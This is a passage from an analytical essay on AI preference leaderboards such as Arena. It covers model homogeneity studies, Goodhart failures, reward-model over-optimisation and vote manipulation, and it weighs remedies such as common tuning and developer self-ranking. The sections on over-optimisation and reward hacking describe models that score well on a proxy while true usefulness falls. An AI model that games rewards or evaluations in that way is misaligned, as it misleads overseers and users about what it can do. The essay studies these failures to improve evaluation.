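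The paper's theory of catch-up doesn't settle whether the differences will last. Raman and colleagues prove that if developers keep closing at least a fixed share of their gap to the leader in every category, and returns to investment diminish, all the gaps eventually disappear and the profiles become identical. The mix of crowding and distinct strengths seen so far must be either a stage on the way to full convergence or a sign that catch-up stops short. The proof that competition produces catch-up requires every kind of investment to help every lagging capability at least a little, which isn't true in the example of the two specialists and may not be true of real developers.

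Usage has spread out as well. Raman and colleagues used data from January 2025 to September 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. They measured concentration by the "effective number" of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four models with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 1.9. By August 2026, the effective number of models in use had grown by a factor of 2.4, and that of developers by 2.7.

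They see this as potentially encouraging, since many similarly good models with different strengths would give people a choice. But usage would also spread out if the models were interchangeable and customers picked whichever was cheapest that week. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's model usage, and some of its traffic goes through automatic routers that choose the model for the customer.

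Raman and colleagues also caution that their results do not establish that evaluation caused the convergence. Competition and model development change together, and there is no comparable set of developers without a leaderboard. Cheaper computing or the spread of training methods could have brought models closer even if no developer had tried to win votes.

### Does a win rate reward sameness?

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, are more pessimistic. In their theory, people choose a model for each task separately and usually, but not always, pick the best one. A developer has a fixed amount of total quality to divide among tasks.

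Suppose an existing model gives answers worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points of quality to divide between the tasks. The table compares two ways of dividing them. Its last two columns are totals over both tasks.

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Weighted win rate | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

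A developer that wants a high win rate builds the generalist, which is slightly better than the existing model at both tasks. Users would be much better off with the specialist, because they could use it for one task and the old model for the other. The ordinary win rate favors the generalist because it counts a narrow win as much as a huge one. Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance of being chosen by the value of the answer, and the specialist scores higher on it.

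The ordinary win rate can favour specialists over generalists. A model with only 8 points wins 27% of the time if it splits them evenly and 48% if it specialises fully. A weak newcomer therefore benefits from specialising, but this benefit disappears as it gets stronger.

Developers have an even more direct incentive to make their models alike when two of them are improving existing models. An improvement wins the most extra votes on tasks where the two models are already close in quality, and those tasks are the same for both developers. So both work on the same tasks, although users would gain more if they worked on different ones.

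The weighted win rate has problems too. Improving the worse of two models can hurt users, because they then pick its answer more often even though it is still the worse one. If one model's answer is worth 5 and the other's improves from 1 to 4, the average value users get falls from about 4.9 to 4.7. When a developer is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement does harm, the weighted win rate can give worse results than the ordinary one. It also requires people to say how good an answer is, and Arena asks for simple choices because voters don't share a grading scale.

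Donahue and Raghavan tested the idea on scores from MT-Bench-101, a test with 13 conversational tasks. They gave a hypothetical new model 120 points to spread over the tasks, with a maximum of 10 on each, and had it compete with the three weakest models in their data. Its win rate was highest when it scored between 6.06 and 10 on every task, while its weighted win rate was highest when it scored 10 on 12 tasks and zero on the last. A model with top scores on 12 of 13 tasks is hardly a specialist, so the simulation gives only mild support to the larger claim.

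The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Donahue and Raghavan's model, all developers can trade quality on one task for quality on another at the same rate, so none has a comparative advantage. Developers with equal abilities also converge in Raman and colleagues' game. How alike real models become should therefore depend partly on how much their developers differ in data, staff and methods. Specialised models are also less attractive to someone who pays for only one model and needs it for everything.

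### The same ideas from different developers

Neither theory covers wording or ideas, and arena ratings can't measure them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of both, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from real conversations to over 70 models. They collected 50 answers to each question from every model and analysed 25 of the models in detail.

The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. When two different models answered the same question, the similarity averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and sometimes used the same phrases when describing a collection of iPhone cases. Two models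 produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though both were from Alibaba's Qwen family.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

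Some excess similarity remains under this stricter test. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs came from the same model, so they show that a model repeats itself rather than that different developers' models sound alike. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranges from about the level of two distinct ideas to roughly 0.1 above it, which suggests real but moderate likeness between developers' models.

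Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among 2,150 answers from the original study, the share was 90.2%. They don't dispute that the river dominates, but they object to the original description of the answers as two clusters, a river and a weaver, because the weaver was one of many small minorities.

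People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the models are unusually narrow or just conventional. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of those they received came from language models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of language models. Different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even after adjusting for how the answers were structured. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) summarises the study and adds that prompts asking for more creativity made the models' answers slightly more diverse, though still less diverse than people's. Wenger and Kenett's study is probably the strongest evidence that models share ideas to an unusual degree,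 although the models it tested are now old.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the vocabulary of models' explanations of statistics problems. The average similarity was 0.509 between models from the same developer and 0.481 between models from different developers, so the developer made little difference. However, more technical writing leaves less room for variety, because anyone explaining a hypothesis test has to use much the same words.

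### Are answers becoming more alike over time?

Evidence conflicts on whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) covers three years of models and reports growing similarity. In one test, which asks for original uses of an everyday object, the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. The distance also fell in all 1,000 random resamplings of the models and on a second set of prompts from Jiang and colleagues' dataset.

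*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite on three representative measures: between 2024 and 2026, models became more like themselves and less like one another. It also finds that different models tend to say similar things but begin and end their answers in distinctive ways. Both papers could be right if models are coming to share ideas while keeping their own styles, or even making them more distinct. A reader could then recognise which company's model wrote an answer and still get the same suggestion from all of them.

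*The One-Word Census* (2026) avoids the problem of presentation by asking 105 models for one-word answers. It measures how surprising each answer is given what the other models choose. Across 58 models from six large providers, newer models tended to give more predictable answers, but the trend was weak (rank correlation -0.27, p = 0.042). Anthropic's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, then rose to between 1.67 and 1.98 for three models of the next generation. So the trend towards consensus can reverse within one company while it still competes on the same leaderboard.

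### What else could make models alike?

Models may be alike because their developers train them on much of the same public text. A model trained on thousands of passages that describe time as a river will naturally produce the same metaphor. This would make models alike even if nobody ranked them.

Developers also train on text from other companies' models, either deliberately or because the web now contains so much of it. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and this kind of contamination as possible explanations for the similarity between models, but did not test either. Developers can also copy rivals' models by training on arena data. In the October 2026 experiment with ten training agents, some agents trained their models on rivals' winning answers.

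Preference training is a third possibility, and Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that it can pull a model away from the variety of human answers. The answers people like best are not necessarily the ones they would write. If $p_H(y)$ is the share of people who would give answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is how much people like it, then preference training aims for something like

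$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_H(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the training. Suppose half of people would answer a question with a rule and half with an anecdote, and the rule has a reward 1 point higher. At $\lambda = 1$, the model gives the rule 73% of the time. At $\lambda = -1$, which rewards what people dislike, it gives the rule 27% of the time. Either way it has moved away from people's own even split.

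Yuan and colleagues tested this on two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, using answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. They weighted all answers equally when training some copies, and favored popular or unpopular answers when training others. In all four combinations of model and website, strong weighting in either direction made the model worse at predicting new human answers than equal weighting did. Random weights also made the model worse than equal weighting in all 40 further runs.

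DPO also moved models' answers further from people's in all four cases where the models had first learned to imitate the human answers. Without that first step, DPO on the human-written pairs brought the answers closer to people's in three of four cases, presumably because the models were learning from human writing at the same time.

These experiments compare each model with people, so they don't show whether different developers' models become alike. The random weights narrow each model's range of answers, but two developers using different random weights would probably end up with models that favour different answers. Preference training can make developers' models alike only if their rewards favour the same things.

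Models that compete on one leaderboard may well become alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or people disagreed about them. A reward model can therefore score one answer well above another that people like just as much, and training then makes the higher-scoring answer more common. These arbitrary preferences might differ if every developer had its own data and reward model, but public votes and shared preference datasets make developers more likely to train towards the same ones.

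The One-Word Census also points to training after the base model, to which it attributes the gap between one conformist model and one of the most divergent. But voters' taste for headings, bullet points and length can't directly explain why models choose the same word, because a single word has none of these. Preference training of some kind might explain it, as might training on other models' answers, which happens at the same stage.

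In the October experiment, the models' answer lengths became more similar after the agents saw votes, but that could have happened without the votes, and it doesn't show whether the models' ideas also became more similar. A direct test would be to train several different base models on the same votes, and train copies of them on separate sets of preferences from different people. If the models trained on the same votes ended up with more similar ideas than the copies did, the shared feedback would be the likely reason.

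## Do the rankings still measure what they are used for?

Arena's ratings are still a fair guide to what its visitors prefer, but a weaker guide to how capable a model is, especially on long or difficult work. On such work, other tests show large differences between models that Arena's voters rate about equally. Training on votes could have contributed to this mismatch, but so could the kinds of questions visitors ask, and it is unclear whether the mismatch has grown.

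### What people take a rating to show

A rating measures only how often an arena's visitors chose a model's answers over those of other models. Most leaderboard readers want to know more than that. Some assume that the top model can solve the widest range of hard problems. A law firm that needs help with contracts wants to know which model will be most useful for that job.

Arena encourages the broader readings by inviting people to vote for "the world's best AI models" and describing the process as "real-world evaluation". IT之家 is more cautious and notes in its weekly digest that Arena's tables reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

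The loop could damage the broader readings while leaving the narrow one intact. To see how, split a model's rating into two parts. One part comes from capability, and the other, which I'll call appeal, comes from everything else that wins votes, such as tone and layout. If the two parts vary independently between models, with standard deviations $s_C$ and $s_A$, and both follow bell curves, then the share of a rating lead that one should put down to capability is

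$$\frac{s_C^2}{s_C^2 + s_A^2}$$

Suppose that capability varies by 60 points and appeal by 20. Capability's share of the variance in ratings is then 90%, so a 30-point lead suggests a 27-point lead in capability. If some developers then train heavily on votes while others don't, appeal might also come to vary by 60 points. Capability's share would fall to 50%, and the same 30-point lead would suggest a lead of only 15 points in capability. Every vote would still be sincere, and the ratings would predict the next vote just as well as before.

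Appeal and usefulness overlap more than the formula implies, since a clear layout helps people use an answer. But a developer can often improve tone or layout more easily than reasoning, and a reward based on votes increases with either kind of improvement.

### Can a preference ranking be wrong about preference?

Defenders of arenas can reply that a preference ranking only has to measure preferences accurately, and that nobody can tell voters they are wrong about their own taste. This is a good answer to critics such as Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. Their main evidence is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't show that voters reward persuasion. A ranking of what typical users like on typical questions would be worth having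 anyway.

However, the defence applies only to the people who voted and the questions they asked. Arena's voters are self-selected and write their own prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) found that about 20% of a sample of one million prompts met at least six of its criteria for a hard prompt. Someone whose questions are nearly all hard would need a different ranking, which is why LMSYS created a separate category for hard prompts.

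Fleisig and colleagues found that models' win rates vary widely from one kind of prompt to another, so the mix of prompts affects the rankings. In one simulation, they raised a model's rank just by adding copies of real battles in the language where it did best. They were studying deliberate manipulation, but the same would happen if an arena became popular in a new country. Scale AI reports who uses its arena and what they ask, which at least helps readers judge whether those users resemble their own.

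Aggregating sincere votes is also difficult. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry ratings put B first, although most voters prefer A to B. If C is removed, A comes first. Fleisig and colleagues trace this to an equivalence between Bradley-Terry ratings and the Borda count, an election rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals voters place below it. So even with perfect data, a ranking can place a model above one that most people prefer to it. The ranking also depends on which other models are competing, and the feedback loop changes those competitors. If many developers train towards one style,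 every model's rating increasingly reflects how it does against opponents in that style.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies their distinction to tests of language models.

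Regressional failure happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. A developer that publishes the best of many private scores benefits from luck in this way. New votes soon remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of appeal. If half of the variation in ratings comes from appeal, a buyer who picks a model with a 40-point lead should expect 20 points of extra capability, however many people have voted.

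In extremal failure, a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down outside it. NVIDIA's reward model learned from ordinary answers that longer was often better. The language model trained on it then wrote answers several times as long, and there was little evidence that longer was still better at that length.

Causal failure occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. On Compar:IA, for example, the models people liked also used more bold text, which made bold text itself look more valuable than it was. Adding bold text to a weak model's answers is unlikely to make them as good as a strong model's.

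Adversarial failure requires someone who knows the measure and has a different goal. A developer could enter a version tuned to win votes, gain the publicity, and release a different version to users. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick looks like an example, though Meta described the high-scoring version as experimental. Vote manipulation is a separate threat to validity. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that reversing just three well-chosen votes in a public set of about 57,000 arena votes was enough to change the leader.

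Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing the kind of failure from the symptom. A model that wins votes but disappoints its users could be a case of any of the four kinds. Maverick fits extremal failure about as well as adversarial failure, since its experimental version took a style that voters mildly liked to an extreme. To decide between them, we would need evidence about why Meta entered that version and how it trained it.

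### When the reward keeps rising

Reward over-optimisation is a well-studied form of extremal failure in training. As a developer optimises a language model harder against a reward model, the reward keeps rising, but people's real preference for the answers rises at first and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Collecting human judgements at every step would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to see how good the answers really were. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance between the optimised model and its starting point. When they simply picked the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed

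$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and after reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start sooner. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, in the formula for picking the best answer.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
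|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The reward model's own score for the chosen answer goes up in every row. But the true score is no better when choosing from 22,000 answers than from six, because the extra search mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates. Larger reward models, and those trained on more labels, reached higher true scores.

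If a developer over-optimises against a reward model, people like the new answers less and the model's rating falls, so an arena can detect the problem. But votes are also only a proxy for usefulness. If a developer over-optimises for votes, the rating can keep rising after usefulness has peaked, and detecting this requires a measure from outside the arena.

Recent evidence from real people covers parts of the curve. In the October 2026 experiment with ten training agents, only the two models that went through eleven rounds of preference training without new votes fell further behind on the adjusted ratings. Over-optimisation would produce that pattern, but the drops were far smaller than the margin of error.

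The randomised experiment with "Love" reactions is stronger evidence. The heavily trained chatbot received the most reactions but also developed a new fault, as one would expect near or beyond the peak. Locating the peak would take a separate measure of how well the chatbot served people, because reaction counts can't show where it is. OpenAI's GPT-4o update comes closest to the full sequence, from approval in testing to withdrawal, but the evidence of decline was largely OpenAI's own judgement.

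### Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2

In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard gave Meta's Muse Wonder 1511 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 1503, IT之家 reported. That gap implies Muse Wonder would win 51% of votes between the two. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, scored Fable 5.2 far higher than Muse Wonder on its Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Muse Wonder 44, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), respectively.

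The comparison is reasonably fair. Both organisations tested both models at the "max" effort setting, which makes a model reason for longest. The setting matters a lot, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at max. Neither of Muse Wonder's scores belongs to Muse Wonder Full, which is a separate model. Muse Wonder's index score dates from two weeks after version 5 of the index came out, and Fable 5.2's comes from version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows that the index had reached version 5.0.2 by December 5, with updates to two of its nine tests. Revisions that small are unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points.

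"Max" doesn't mean the same amount of work for each developer's model. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per index task and Muse Wonder $6.95. Fable's listed prices are only twice as high, so it probably also used about twice as many tokens. Artificial Analysis tested Fable with a "default fallback", presumably a substitute model that handles some requests. It is unclear whether Arena did the same.

The 8-point lead on Arena is not a real lead either, because the margins of error are 6 points for Muse Wonder and 9 for Fable 5.2, which makes the difference 8 points give or take about 11. Voters rated the two about equally, and it is unclear why a model so far ahead on the index isn't ahead on Arena. The table adds three other models for comparison. Artificial Analysis doesn't give an effort setting for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the settings for the other models match.

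| Model | Arena text rating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1520 ±5 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1511 ±6 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1503 ±9 | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 ±8 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 1482 ±5 | 32 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 have the same rating but are 14 points apart on the index, so the mismatch between rating and index score is not unique to Muse Wonder and Fable.

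The simplest explanation is that most people's questions are too easy to separate the two models. In the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the model was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are 3 points apart on Arena. If a fifth of Arena's prompts are still hard, as in LMSYS's 2024 sample, Fable 5.2 could win 60% of the votes on those against Muse Wonder and still trail slightly overall by losing the easier prompts 54% to 46%. A small difference in tone could cause that loss.

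Costs show how different the work is. According to Arena, the median request to Fable 5.2 in its creative-writing category cost $0.24. The average index task cost about 110 times as much and took 44 minutes. The index weights four areas equally: coding, science, office-type knowledge work, and general knowledge and reasoning. If Muse Wonder were 42 points worse at coding and science and equally good at everything else, that would account for the whole gap, and many of Arena's visitors would not notice.

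Arena's data support this explanation. Its *Coding Index* (2026) uses more than a million sessions in which people gave AI agents real work to estimate how much the choice of model improves the outcome. Fable 5.2 leads that index with 1487 points, 224 more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but both versions score 1503 on the text leaderboard. Arena therefore finds a large improvement in long coding tasks and none in ordinary chat. The coding index still partly reflects approval, since it counts praise and complaints as well as completed tasks. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 comes second to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5.

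The loop could still have played a part. Meta tuned a model for conversation in 2025, and if it did so again, Muse Wonder's appeal might be making up for weaker capability. In creative writing, where taste should matter most, the order is reversed. Fable 5.2 is first with 1525 points and Muse Wonder is 12th with 1488, a lead that would give Fable about 55% of the votes between them. This is only weak evidence against the loop's influence, since what appeals in a story may differ from what appeals in an explanation. One can't say how much of Muse Wonder's rating comes from training on votes without knowing what Meta trained it on.

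### Has agreement with other measures fallen?

Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2 show a disagreement at only one point in time, so they can't by themselves show erosion. The most direct sign of erosion would be a steady fall in how well arena ratings agree with expert judgement, success at real tasks or results on hard tests.

The figures so far don't form a series, so it is an open question whether agreement between the rankings and other measures has fallen over the years. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's voters agreed with expert raters in 72% to 83% of comparisons. This is a useful baseline, but the models involved are now obsolete. The comparison of Compar:IA's ranking with an index of capabilities gives a single figure for 2026, and the October experiment compared ratings with benchmarks only twice, on ten models.

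Even a long series would be easy to misread. With the two-part rating from earlier, the correlation between ratings and capability is

$$\frac{s_C}{\sqrt{s_C^2 + s_A^2}}$$

which is 0.95 when capability varies by 60 points and appeal by 20. If appeal comes to vary by 60 points, the correlation drops to 0.71. But it also drops to 0.71 if appeal stays as it was and capability comes to vary by only 20 points, because rival developers have caught up with one another. Training on votes could cause the first change, while the second can happen without it.

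The two cases differ in the spread of the ratings. The standard deviation grows from 63 points to 85 in the first case and shrinks to 28 in the second. Raman and colleagues found that gaps near the top of Arena's leaderboard have shrunk by more than half since 2024, which looks much more like the second case. So a lower correlation among today's leading models would not be good evidence of erosion by itself. Tracking how many points a model's rating typically lies from what its capability predicts would be more informative. That measure would still miss erosion in which every developer increased its models' appeal by the same amount, because none of these figures would change.

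The outside measure also has to stay consistent over time, and benchmarks often don't. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. Replacing saturated benchmarks can make scores from before and after the change hard to compare. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. A study spanning that change could find a sudden shift in agreement with Arena that was unrelated to voters. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to track capability on one continuous scale, which should suit such a study better.

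Expert judgments could provide a more stable standard of comparison. Every six months, researchers could draw a few hundred battles from an arena and ask specialists to check the facts and pick the better answer, without seeing the vote or the models' names. The pairs would need to have similar rating gaps each time, since voters and experts agree more easily when one model is much better. If the feedback loop is causing agreement between voters and experts to decline, it should fall most for models whose developers train on votes. NVIDIA discloses that it does this, but most leading developers don't say whether they do, so for now outsiders could run only a rough version of that test.

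## Which changes to leaderboards would weaken the loop?

Most proposed changes would make rankings more accurate without stopping models from learning voters' tastes. They remove the advantage developers get from luck, submitting near-identical entries or practicing on a particular test, but a model that has learned what voters like would keep its high rating under nearly all of them. Ranking models on votes that developers never see would weaken the loop more directly, though it would help much more if those votes came from people with different standards.

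### The same preparation for every model

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a benchmark with fixed questions as a game between developers. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality $\theta$ and can spend effort $e$ on extra training that helps only on the benchmark. The model's score rises with both. A developer ranked $j$th gets a reward $R_j$, such as publicity or new users, so its payoff is

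$$R_{\text{rank}} - c(e)$$

where $c(e)$ is the cost of the effort. The developers know one another's quality, but the benchmark's designer sees only the scores.

Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has an equilibrium, it ranks the models by quality and no developer puts any effort into benchmark-specific training. The developer of a better model can reach any given score with less effort, so a weaker model can't stay ahead in equilibrium. The developer of the weakest model therefore gets the last-place reward however much effort it makes, so it makes none. The developer just above can then stay ahead without any effort, and the same argument applies to each developer further up the ranking.

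But often there is no equilibrium. Suppose that first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and that the developer of the weaker model can overtake the stronger one at a cost of 1. If neither developer has spent anything, overtaking brings a net gain of 5. The stronger model's developer then gains by retaking the lead, and the two outspend each other until one decides that the extra reward of 6 isn't worth the cost. It stops spending, so its rival can stop too, and the race begins again. This happens whenever moving up one place, anywhere in the table, is worth more than it costs to narrowly overtake the model above. That is more likely when scores are close together, as they now are near the top of Arena's leaderboard.

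The theorem covers only developers who each choose a definite amount of effort, not those who randomise. It describes a competition that never settles, but gives no measure of how wrong the ranking would be at any given moment.

The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Such training has diminishing returns, so a developer that has already done it loses most of its head start, and doing more of it achieves less. If tuning raised the effort needed to overtake in the example from 1 to 8, the weaker developer would have no reason to try.

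To estimate the size of the effect, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If the models weren't all tuned first, 18 extra training steps on one model would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps, a figure extrapolated from fitted curves. The models all came from one family, and the experiment used size as a stand-in for quality. It is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't test how rival companies would behave.

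The theory also assumes that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. This is plausible for hard questions but less so for tone and layout, which a small model may learn as easily as a large one. For example, Gemma-SimPO outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, although arena voters clearly preferred GPT-4o. If the assumption fails, a ranking could settle in the wrong order.

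Tuning costs the evaluator money, and the resulting ranking describes tuned models that nobody uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may also make it harder to distinguish a model's general ability from its ability to adapt.

### Tuning without a training set

Many tests have no suitable training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) avoid this problem by tuning each model on the test questions without the answers. They first teach the model the format, using reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then writes many answers to each test question, and training rewards the most common one.

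Both steps matter. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step on a medical diagnosis test, a small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself.

With both steps, the correlation between models' rankings on two mathematics tests rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning originally scored about 27 percentage points higher than the base model on average. After Wang and Heckel tuned all of them in the same way, the gap nearly vanished. Models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

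Wang and Heckel tuned models on half of a test's questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, which suggests that the models were not just memorising the test. In a trial with a small model, their method took 6.6 times as much compute as direct testing, compared with 32 times for ordinary tuning.

Neither version would transfer easily to an arena. The experiments used models whose weights the researchers could change, while an arena accesses closed models through their developers' services. A developer could do the tuning itself, but the arena would have to trust it not to tune more than its rivals did. Open-ended prompts are an even bigger obstacle for the version without a training set. The most common answer to a sum is often correct, but a request for a wedding speech has no single correct answer for a majority to agree on. Wang and Heckel say that majority voting is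 unsuitable even for computer code.

An arena could instead tune every model on the same votes. The Cohere experiment on arena data suggests that returns to such training diminish. Dominguez-Olmedo's proposal to release all of Arena's data would be a voluntary version of this. It would make the competition fairer but also push every model towards the same voters' tastes. Common tuning therefore looks useful for fixed tests of open-weight models, but could worsen homogenisation in an arena.

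### Near-copies

A developer that enters the same model twice gets two chances at a lucky rating. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by treating Arena's published ratings from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places when their developers added a single copy. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

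One proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The arena then fits ratings as usual, but caps each model's rating at that of the lowest-rated model its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true rating is 1500, and they score 1492 and 1508. At present, its best entry gets 1508. Under the new rule, the developer keeps the 1508 only if it ranked that copy first. If it ranked the other copy first, both get 1492. The developer can't know in advance which copy will score higher, so its best entry averages 1500, the same as if it had entered the model once, and the arena doesn't need to detect copies.

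In the simulations, this change removed nearly all the gain from copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made a fair number of mistakes ranking their own models.

Developers don't always benefit from ranking their own models honestly, though. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could lead the table of open models. If the company ranks the closed model first and that model has an unlucky result, the open model's rating falls too. Hays and colleagues offer a variant that applies the correction separately within each table. Developers then do best by ranking honestly, but two models could appear in opposite orders in different tables. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

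A more serious gap is that developers can enter models one after another. A developer could submit a copy, see its rating, then submit another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy got a high rating by chance. An arena can't forbid developers from ranking new models above old ones, because most new models are supposed to be better.

The guarantee also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters correctly. If it does, adding a competitor barely changes the order of the others. With real votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that a model typically rose one to seven places when they added ten copies of the competitor that helped it most, and one model rose from 19th to fourth. Making developers rank their own models doesn't prevent this, because the copies can affect other models' ratings without being rated highly themselves.

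### Limits on private variants

You-Rank-We-Rank removes the benefit of luck, but developers can still gain by choosing among variants that really differ. Hays and colleagues see private testing as a useful way for developers to learn which of their models is best, as long as the public rating uses only fresh votes. The gain from choosing among different variants is a larger concern for the feedback loop than luck, because it rewards developers for selecting models that suit voters' tastes.

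A cap would reduce that gain. In the earlier example of private testing, the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the top scorer can expect a real gain of about 36 points over its average variant. With a cap of three, the gain would be about 15 points. The developer could still screen variants with its own reward model or paid raters, but it would lose direct access to the voters who decide the ranking.

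Such a cap would affect some large developers much more than others. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. A cap of three or four would hardly have affected xAI or OpenAI, but it would have ruled out most of Meta's 27 variants.

Arena instead regulates what happens after the test. After the Llama 4 Maverick episode, it promised to update its policies, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one they will release. If the model isn't public within two weeks of the score's publication, or turns out to be different, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the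 developer must also provide access for at least 30 days.

This rule deals well with the problem Maverick exposed, because readers can now get the model that earned the rating. But it may strengthen another part of the loop, because a developer that wants a high rank can no longer limit the crowd-pleasing version to the arena and so has more reason to give it to all its users.

### Telling developers less

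Limits on what repeated submissions reveal go back to machine-learning competitions. On Kaggle, a site that hosts them, teams see a score after each submission of predictions. They can raise that score without building a better predictor by keeping whatever happens to work on the test sample.

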